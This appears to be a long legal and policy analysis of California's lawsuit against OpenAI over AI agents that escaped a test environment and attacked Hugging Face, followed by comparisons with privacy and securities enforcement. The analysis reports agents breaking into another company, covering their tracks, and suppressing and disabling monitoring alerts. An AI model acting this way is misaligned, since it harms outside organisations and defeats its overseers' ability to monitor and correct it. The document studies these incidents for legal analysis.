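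| It tested models in environments strong enough to contain them | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment |
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It kept testing despite evidence that the safeguards were too weak |
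| Its Preparedness Framework called for continuous monitoring | It never put the required monitoring system in place |

The last allegation looks the easiest to prove. OpenAI's engineering records should show whether the monitoring system existed, and a judge would need little expert help to read them. The claim about constant oversight is also fairly specific. "Appropriate safeguards" is much vaguer, and there the state is arguing, as the FTC did with Eli Lilly, that an embarrassing accident shows a general assurance was false.

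California also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during tests. On its own, this is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a developer has to test a model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests to learn how dangerous it could be. Such testing contradicts OpenAI's assurances only if the company told people it kept safeguards on during tests, or if it removed them from the model without strengthening the environment around it.

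Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI called it unprecedented. Who is right may depend on earlier incidents. According to EconoTimes, the state alleges that in May and June OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code, and made about 17,000 edits to the website DseWiki. RubyGems suspended new registrations for several days in May. If OpenAI knew at the time that its agents were responsible, it would struggle to argue that the July attack was unforeseeable. If it found out only later, the state would have a stronger argument for poor monitoring than for recklessness.

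### The public nuisance claim

In California, a public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state fears interference with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. The California Attorney General's office argued in its announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

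This claim could reach further than the first because it does not depend on a promise. A developer that published no safety framework and said nothing about its testing could still create a nuisance. If the court accepts that theory, companies would gain much less by keeping their commitments vague.

California's courts have been fairly receptive to nuisance claims against manufacturers. In 2017 an appeal court held former lead paint makers liable for promoting their paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But that paint was already on the walls of a great many homes, whereas OpenAI's agents have so far harmed fairly few organisations, and the attacks on hospitals and power grids that the state fears haven't happened. A judge may find that repeated escapes endanger the public, or may decide that Hugging Face suffered a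 private injury and should bring its own case.

### Eighty incidents or 27?

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The gap does not prove deception, because the state would have to show that OpenAI implied its public list was complete, or that the missing incidents made its safety assurances misleading. The two totals may also use different definitions of "loss of control", which could cover both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into another company. OpenAI says most of the cases it has identified were low in severity and had little or no impact. Nobody outside the company can check this without more details about the 53.

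Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing selected incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, citing the BBC).

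Large companies often take longer than seven weeks to answer a broad subpoena, so the slow response is only modest evidence of bad faith. The case is also quite different from Uber's. Uber's security chief hid a breach from investigators, while OpenAI itself admitted the figure of 80 and is accused of withholding the details. Suing gives Bonta the right to demand documents and sworn testimony under a judge's supervision.

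### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since July, OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. The company also promised to keep sharing information with Bonta's office and to help develop industry-wide safety standards.

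The August report describes more specific changes. OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also said the July incident had not affected its own customers' data or the availability of its products.

Pusateri is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have all said their models staged similar attacks. This weakens Bonta's claim that a particular culture at OpenAI explains the hack. But it doesn't excuse OpenAI legally, because a company usually can't defend a dangerous practice by showing that its rivals share it. The rivals' statements may even help the state, because OpenAI would find it harder to call a danger unforeseeable when every major developer has identified it.

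OpenAI could more persuasively argue that the test was meant to find out how dangerous its models were, which regulators want developers to do. A large penalty might lead companies to test less, just as COPPA has led some services not to ask their users' ages. Bonta would presumably answer that he objects to the poor containment, not the testing. Whether developers understand that distinction will depend on how precisely a court draws it.

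### Why SB 53 did not cover the hack

SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack apparently caused neither. State officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, and whether that applies here is harder to decide. The BBC reported that the agents tried to cover their tracks, but the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that agents looking for test answers posed no such risk. A critic could reply that 700 agents able to break into a well-known technology company would be extremely dangerous with a different goal.

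SB 53 also requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework, even when there is no reportable incident, so the allegation about missing monitoring could have supported a claim for up to $1 million. But the complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, which have advantages for the state. They contain no exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, they don't require the state to connect OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk, and they let a judge order the company to change how it works. Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly, because breaking another law is one way to violate the Unfair Competition Law.

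State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Even if nobody had been hurt, they would have had to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of such harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request. OpenAI might still have disputed whether the hack increased that risk, but it would have had a harder time arguing that the law didn't cover the incident.

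Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. Eight California members of Congress also opposed the bill. SB 53 was narrow enough to become law, which is a point in its favor. A high reporting threshold could also keep the state's workload manageable. If one developer lost control of its agents more than 80 times, mostly with minor effects, a duty to report every case could overwhelm a small state office.

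But a legislature could close the gap without requiring reports of every minor incident. It could require a report whenever a developer's model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone is injured. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and it would leave a company little room to argue about whether an incident posed a catastrophic risk.

### The 2025 restructuring agreement

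OpenAI began as a non-profit, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, oversees charitable assets in the state. This gave him considerable leverage when the company wanted to reorganise its business as a for-profit corporation. He let the plan go ahead in October 2025, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists "safety will be prioritized" among the concessions he secured.

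The agreement was binding and included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. One commitment was to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security. The restructuring also left the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business, OpenAI Group, and Bonta has sued both.

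OpenAI made these promises directly to an official who can go to court, and it could not simply rewrite them as it can its Preparedness Framework. Few AI safety commitments are like this. To enforce the agreement, Bonta would not have to show that OpenAI had misled a consumer. But a promise to have a committee review each model is mostly about procedure. OpenAI could have kept it and still have let its agents escape during a test.

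The agreement may also have made the lawsuit more likely. Bonta had told the public that the concessions he won would make OpenAI put safety first, so when the hack came less than nine months later, he had a reason to show that he meant it.

### How large could the penalty be?

Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants, a violation could cost up to $5,000. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the total depends almost entirely on how the court counts them.

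| What the court counts | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agents that allegedly attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Actions recorded during the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Misleading communications, if there were as many as in the Johnson & Johnson case | 241,630 | $1.2 billion |

The lowest figure would be trivial. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $400,000 about every ten minutes.

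The highest figure comes from the method California's courts used in the state's case against Johnson & Johnson. The state accused the company of misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. In 2020 a judge counted 275,195 deceptive communications, such as brochures and the implants' instructions, and fined the company $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million. An appeal court cut this to $302 million in 2022 because the state could not show what the company's salespeople had said in 33,565 conversations.

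OpenAI's statements would be easier to document than a sales conversation, since most appeared in writing on its website. But they might be harder to count, because a judge could treat a web page as one statement or count every Californian who opened it. Few people may have opened a page about test environments, and the state would need 20,000 violations at the full rate to reach $100 million. Part of the Johnson & Johnson total also came from a separate false advertising law, which the title page of the OpenAI complaint does not cite.

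The judge must also consider how serious and persistent the violations were, whether they were wilful, and how rich the defendant is. OpenAI's wealth would raise the penalty, though its public report and fixes might lower it. Bonta has also asked for the profits from the alleged violations, but it is hard to calculate what a company earned from a test that went wrong.

### Why the injunction may matter more

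*California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to force changes in the company's business practices, along with the penalties. An injunction could control what OpenAI does inside its research environment before it releases a model, which no American regulator can do now. A judge could require stronger isolation, a person on duty during dangerous tests, a log of every loss of control, or regular reports to the state.

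These orders could harm OpenAI far more than the fines, because they might slow its research. In September, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, which lasted from 25 September to 1 October, according to the complaint. A longer delay under a court order would matter a great deal to a company racing its competitors. OpenAI could also have to pay up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately, and a judge could hold it in contempt.

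To get an injunction, the state has to show that the conduct is likely to continue or recur. OpenAI will point to its new safeguards. Boone reports that Bonta has already cited two later disclosures to counter that argument. In early October, the company revealed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

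An order against OpenAI will be difficult to word, because requiring "adequate safeguards" would leave the parties still disputing what counts as adequate. In 2018 a federal appeal court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do. That ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but a judge would have the same problem deciding later whether OpenAI had complied. There is also no settled technical standard to borrow. Johnson notes that METR, which tests frontier models, told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing.

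### What the state has to prove

| Issue | California must show | OpenAI's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent practice | Its statements were likely to deceive the people they addressed | They described aims, or were part of a public debate about AI and not advertising |
| Unfair practice | The harm from its testing outweighed the benefits, or the testing failed another test the court adopts | Dangerous models need testing, and the damage was limited |
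| Public nuisance | Its conduct was a substantial cause of an unreasonable interference with a public right | The agents affected a few organisations, and the wider fears are speculative |
| Penalties | How many violations each defendant committed | The Foundation did not run the tests |
| Injunction | The conduct is likely to continue or recur | It has already fixed the test environment |

California's Supreme Court has considered the free speech argument before, in a case against Nike. Nike had defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters, and a campaigner sued it under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging that it had lied. In 2002 the court ruled that these statements could count as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection, even though they were about how Nike made its shoes rather than the shoes themselves. The parties settled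 before a trial. OpenAI's statements about how it tests models seem fairly similar, so the ruling should help Bonta, at least with statements aimed partly at customers.

OpenAI may also use SB 53 as a defence. Under a 1999 ruling of the same court, nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law to punish conduct that legislators have considered and decided to allow. OpenAI could argue that legislators did this when they made a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury. But the ruling also distinguishes between permitting something and failing to ban it. Excusing a developer from reporting every harmless escape does not permit it to let its agents hack other companies. The defence looks weak against the claims about testing and somewhat stronger against any complaint that OpenAI should have published all 80 incidents.

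Congress could change the legal position, and Barmann reports that a broad AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic is still pending there. But a federal law that overrode state AI rules might not affect this case, because Bonta is relying on general laws that apply to every business.

A legal non-profit has separately sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls that suit completely without merit.

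As of early December 2026, no ruling in Bonta's case or formal response from OpenAI appears to have become public. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so their absence means little. Bonta repeated that OpenAI had put growth ahead of safety in a newsletter of 22 November, the most recent public development (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the company's last appeal failed in 2023. If OpenAI fights as long, the final judgment will arrive in about 2033.

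## What explains which rules are enforced?

California sued OpenAI under two older laws instead of the one it had written for frontier AI developers. Privacy and advertising regulators have made similar choices for decades, enforcing some duties repeatedly and others almost never. The size of penalties, the cost of proving a case and politics each explain part of this pattern. Some scholars add that authorities come to accept companies' policies and audits as compliance in themselves.

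### Penalties and the gain from breaking a rule

Deterrence theory, which economists have applied to law enforcement since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, assumes that a company breaks a rule if it gains more from doing so than it expects to lose. The expected loss is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could earn an extra $20 million by skipping a promised safety test and releasing a model early. Assume that outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing and that 20% of the breaches they notice end in a penalty, which makes the overall chance of a penalty 10%. The 20% figure is somewhat generous, since about 14% of the FTC's COPPA investigations had led to a case by 2022.

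| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $600 million |
| Expected penalty at a 10% chance | $100,000 | $60 million |
| Penalty needed to cancel the gain | $200 million | $200 million |

Under SB 53, the developer would still profit from the breach even if California caught it every time. The EU's maximum penalty could deter the breach, but only if the AI Office normally imposed at least a third of it. A penalty equal to the gain, the starting point of the method Berg favours for COPPA, would also be too small, because a $20 million penalty with a 10% chance of being caught has an expected cost of only $2 million.

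The theory fits the children's apps well, since their developers faced an expected penalty of a few hundred dollars a year and more than half appeared to break the rule. It fits the British children's code less well, because Instagram, YouTube and TikTok changed their settings for teenagers before the British authority had imposed a large fine over children's data. Companies evidently also worry about bad publicity and stricter laws, and some of their staff want to obey the law regardless of the penalty.

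Deterrence theory better explains which rules companies obey than which ones authorities enforce. An agency trying to deter as much harm as possible would look for profitable breaches that are hard to spot, and seek penalties large enough to make up for the breaches it missed. The FTC did nearly the opposite in its Safe Harbor cases against a bagel maker and a motor racing school.

### Staff and the cost of proof

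Those cases make more sense for an agency with a small budget. The FTC told Congress in 2022 that its whole privacy division typically had 40 to 45 full-time staff, and COPPA took up only part of their time. An agency that size can bring many more cases if it picks ones a lawyer can prove from a website and a government list. This explains the many certification cases under Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, and helps explain why Europe's largest privacy fines mostly concern conduct the company admitted.

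But the size of an agency's staff does not predict very well how many cases it brings. The Dutch authority got a much larger budget but did not impose significantly more fines. Safe Harbor settlements jumped in 2014, and the FTC's staff cannot have grown as fast. A tight budget seems to affect which cases an agency prefers more than how many it brings.

### Victims and votes

Authorities bring expensive cases when the public is angry enough. The FTC investigated Facebook again after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and New Mexico took Meta to trial over harm to children. Elected attorneys general have more reason than FTC commissioners to respond to voters, and they have brought most of the chatbot suits.

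The cost of proof and the presence of victims together account for most of the record:

| | Identifiable victims | No identifiable victims |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to prove | Missing parental consent under COPPA; Booking.com's late breach report | False claims of Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield certification |
| Costly to prove | Facebook's breach of its order; New Mexico's case against Meta | Microsoft Passport, and few others |

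Authorities have seldom enforced a duty when the breach was hard to prove and had hurt nobody. Even the Passport case rested partly on claims by Microsoft that were easy to disprove.

The two factors overlap because a victim makes a case easier to prove. Victims can testify to the harm they suffered, and the FTC's unfairness test requires actual or likely injury. A regulator that waits for victims may therefore lack evidence as well as courage.

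### When policies and audits stand in for compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed a different explanation by studying employment discrimination. American civil rights law banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do to prevent it. Employers responded with grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Managers, and later judges, came to treat these as evidence of compliance. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates help decide what it requires.

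*When Organizations Rule*, a study by Edelman and colleagues, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred more to employers' procedures over time. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little power, or when the claim depended on something about the employer that a judge could not observe. Employers were much more likely to win if the judge relied on the existence of a policy without asking whether it was adequate.

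This is fairly strong evidence about judges, but it leaves out disputes that never produced a written opinion. Some of the deference may also have been reasonable, because an employer with a serious grievance procedure might discriminate less. The finding about what judges cannot observe is the most relevant to AI, because judges also cannot observe whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), law professor Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy. He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives of companies that sell compliance products, watched product demonstrations, and read the industry's literature. He concluded that "toothless trainings, audits, and paper trails" were passing for real adherence to the law. According to Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), his list of substitutes for adherence also included privacy policies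 and impact assessments. These closely resemble the documents that AI laws now require.

Waldman's later book, *Industry Unbound*, draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes his finding that companies limit the influence of their privacy staff and redirect the staff's work towards collecting data. These methods are good for learning how compliance goes wrong inside a company, but less useful for estimating how often it does or for judging whether a company with fewer audits would treat its users worse.

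Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan drew a more hopeful conclusion from interviews with a different group, American chief privacy officers whose peers considered them leaders in the field. They conducted these interviews before *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan 2013), which used interviews and questionnaires to study European practice. The officers thought that the FTC's vague standards had increased their influence. Nobody could be sure what the agency would call deceptive or unfair next, so following a checklist was not enough, and senior managers needed someone who could judge where the law and customers' expectations were heading.

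Another weakness of these interviews is that leading privacy officers work for companies that take privacy more seriously than most, and they have reason to believe that their own jobs matter. Waldman also spoke to engineers, who could say whether the privacy officer's advice reached the product.

Both accounts could be right about different companies, or about the same company at different times. A vague duty gives a safety officer influence while managers fear what the regulator might do. If managers learn that a written policy and a clean audit will satisfy the regulator, they have less reason to listen to the officer. If so, such a duty can improve conduct even when the regulator brings very few cases, but probably not when it brings none.

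PwC's favourable assessments of Facebook fit Waldman's account closely, and for years the FTC took no public action. But authorities don't always stay satisfied, as Facebook's 2019 penalty and Judge Wu's refusal to release TikTok from its order show. Paper compliance seems to protect a company mainly until an outsider exposes problems that the compliance process missed.

### The 1978 children's advertising dispute

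Congress and the courts have also limited what the FTC can do, whatever its staff or the public may want. In 1978 the agency proposed to:

- ban television advertising to children too young to understand what an advertisement is;
- ban advertising to older children for the sugary foods that did most damage to their teeth; and
- make companies that advertised other sugary foods to older children pay for health messages.

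Children are a very sympathetic group, but the FTC's proposed rule to protect them nearly destroyed the agency. Tracy Westen, who was in charge of developing the proposal, recalls in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006) that its opponents raised $16 million, equal to a quarter of the FTC's budget. The Washington Post wrote that the rule would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny". In 1980 Congress let the agency's funding lapse, which shut it down briefly, and barred it from using unfairness as the basis for this rule or any similar one.

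People who worked at the FTC disagree about what caused the strong reaction to the proposal. Pertschuk (1981), a former chairman, blamed business lobbying. Beales (2004), then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, replied in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* that lobbying alone could not explain the strength of the reaction, and that people saw the proposal as gross overreach.

Westen thought the reasons were mainly political but conceded that the rule was very hard to write. Only "Captain Kangaroo" had an audience that was about half young children, and the programme most popular with young children, "I Love Lucy", was made for adults. Staff also struggled to define the foods, because potato chips and dried fruit turned out to be among the worst for teeth.

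Westen also regretted putting every remedy into one proposal, because doing so united the cereal, sugar, sweet, toy and broadcasting industries against the FTC. Cigarette makers joined them, fearing they would be next. A federal rule covering every AI safety risk could create a similar coalition.

The dispute had a lasting effect on the FTC's powers. Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, recounts that the agency wrote to two senators in December 1980 to narrow its definition of unfairness, and stopped asking whether a practice was immoral or unethical. Beales argues that the FTC has since done better with specific practices that parents could not control, such as secretly collecting a child's data. In July 2026, Techdirt revived the old insult to attack the FTC's proposal on the accuracy of AI systems.

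### LabMD, AMG Capital and Slaughter

LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory. Around 2005, someone violated company policy by installing LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on the billing manager's computer. The program exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading online. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive a copy.

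The FTC filed a complaint against LabMD in 2013. An administrative judge dismissed it because the agency had not proved that the company's poor security had caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury. The commissioners overruled the judge in 2016 and ordered LabMD to create a reasonable security programme. In June 2018, nine years after the FTC received the file, a federal appeal court threw out the order.

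The court assumed that careless security could be unfair, so it did not take away the FTC's power to bring such cases. It objected to the FTC's order because the order did not tell LabMD to stop doing anything specific. Tjoflat explained that a company can face a large penalty for every day it violates an order, so it has to know exactly what the order requires. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a business-friendly advocacy group, stressed the ruling's point that the FTC would need clear and convincing evidence to prove contempt, which it could hardly have if nobody knew what "reasonable" meant.

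The LabMD ruling has made FTC orders more precise. Since 2019, the FTC has typically added specific requirements to the privacy and security programmes it imposes. OpenX, an advertising company, had to re-check the apps on its exchange periodically and keep a record of the ones it banned. An AI developer could easily challenge in court an order to maintain "adequate safeguards", but would find it much harder to challenge an order to run a named test before each release and keep the results. However, precise requirements go out of date faster and are easier to satisfy on paper.

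The FTC had often gone straight to federal court over a first breach of Section 5 and asked the judge to make the company repay its customers or give up its profits. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in AMG Capital that the law did not allow the FTC to obtain money this way. The ruling overturned a $1.27 billion award against a payday lending business, according to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021).

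The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) sets out the slower route the FTC still has for recovering money. The agency must first win a case before its own administrative judge, then bring a second case in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An honest but careless AI developer would probably never have to pay.

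After the ruling, the FTC could still seek penalties under COPPA, other specific rules and existing orders. That gave the agency another reason to apply old rules to new conduct, as it did with GoodRx less than two years later.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) changed who controls the FTC. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court struck down this restriction by six votes to three, reasoning that the FTC exercises executive power and the president must be able to control those who wield it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the decision gives presidents "a powerful tool to impose policy priorities" across dozens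 of similar agencies.

The ruling makes the FTC's choice of cases depend more openly on the White House, which could lead to more AI enforcement or less. It did not change what Section 5 prohibits or how large a penalty can be. Outsiders may also learn less about the agency. In her dissent on the Facebook settlement, Slaughter told the public what the FTC had decided not to pursue, and such dissents will be rarer when a president can dismiss commissioners from the other party. Congress could respond by requiring a quorum or a supermajority before the agency acts.

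None of these limits directly binds a state attorney general, which is another reason why the states have moved first on chatbots.

### How AI safety differs from privacy

Several features of AI safety should make enforcement weaker than it has been in privacy. Catastrophic harms are rare, and smaller ones can be hard to trace. A person who receives a letter about a data breach knows which company lost the data, but if a criminal uses an AI model to empty someone's bank account, the victim may never learn that a model was involved, let alone whose it was. And when a risk is spread thinly over the whole public, no one has much reason to complain.

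Much of the dangerous activity also happens before a product exists. Jonathan Mayer needed only an iPhone and a computer to catch Google bypassing Safari's privacy settings, but no outsider can inspect a model that a company uses only internally. If OpenAI's agents had never left the company's network, California might not have known to ask about OpenAI's other losses of control.

National security gives governments a reason to avoid public enforcement. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so the federal government is a customer of the companies it is supposed to police. A trial could also reveal how to steal a model or use it in an attack. Officials may prefer to fix a problem privately, and a safety rule could then influence a company without producing a public case.

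On the other hand, there are very few AI companies to watch. At two COPPA cases a year, each app that appeared to break the rule had about a 1 in 1,650 chance of facing a case in a given year. Two cases a year spread evenly over the 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025 would give each a 1 in 6 chance. AI cases will probably take more work, but even one case every two years would give each company a 1 in 24 chance, nearly 70 times higher than for the apps. But each of these companies can afford excellent lawyers and has considerable political influence.

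Alarm after an incident can also speed up enforcement. Bonta sued OpenAI within months of the Hugging Face attack, which is very fast by the standards of privacy enforcement. But the Safe Harbor cases came in bursts and then slowed, so a surge in 2026 does not mean authorities will be as active in 2030.

Whistleblowers may matter more in AI safety than they have in privacy, because outsiders can see so little of the evidence. A former employee of Cambridge Analytica helped expose the Facebook scandal, and a compliance employee at TikTok had recognised the danger in writing. An engineer who saw a developer skip a test could give an authority the fact it needs. However, SB 53 protects only some whistleblowers and offers them no reward.

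The small number of companies is probably the most dependable of these advantages, because it does not require a scandal or a whistleblower. It helps much less with duties that require expert judgement, since an authority overseeing only 12 companies still has to prove that their safeguards were inadequate.

### Securities fraud as a rival comparison

A false statement about safety can also mislead investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, has already brought cases over exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of it. Those cases resemble the FTC's case against Workado. Alphabet's $350 million settlement with shareholders over the Google+ flaw suggests a larger difference between securities law and consumer protection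 law, because Alphabet paid for not disclosing a risk that no privacy regulator had treated as a reportable breach.

| | Consumer protection | Securities law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Mainly the FTC and attorneys general | The SEC and shareholders |
| Which statements matter | Those likely to affect a customer's choice | Those important to a reasonable investor |
| What usually prompts a case | Complaints or harm to users | A fall in the share price |
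| State of mind | Often irrelevant | Shareholders usually have to prove intent or recklessness |
| Who is most exposed | Companies with many users, especially children | Companies with publicly traded shares |

A misleading statement about catastrophic risk from frontier AI is more likely to be challenged under securities law than under consumer protection law. A person choosing a chatbot may not care how well a developer contains its experimental models, but an investor should, because one serious escape could bring lawsuits, a court-ordered pause in research or the loss of major customers. Shareholders' lawyers also don't depend on an agency's budget, and the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million.

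Securities law would do less for children and other users, because their injuries count only if they affect the company's value. It also gives less protection when the developer is private, although a private company can still commit fraud when it raises money. If skipping a safety test leads to an early and profitable release, the share price may rise, and shareholders would have nothing to sue over until something went wrong. Consumer protection authorities have also usually acted at that point.
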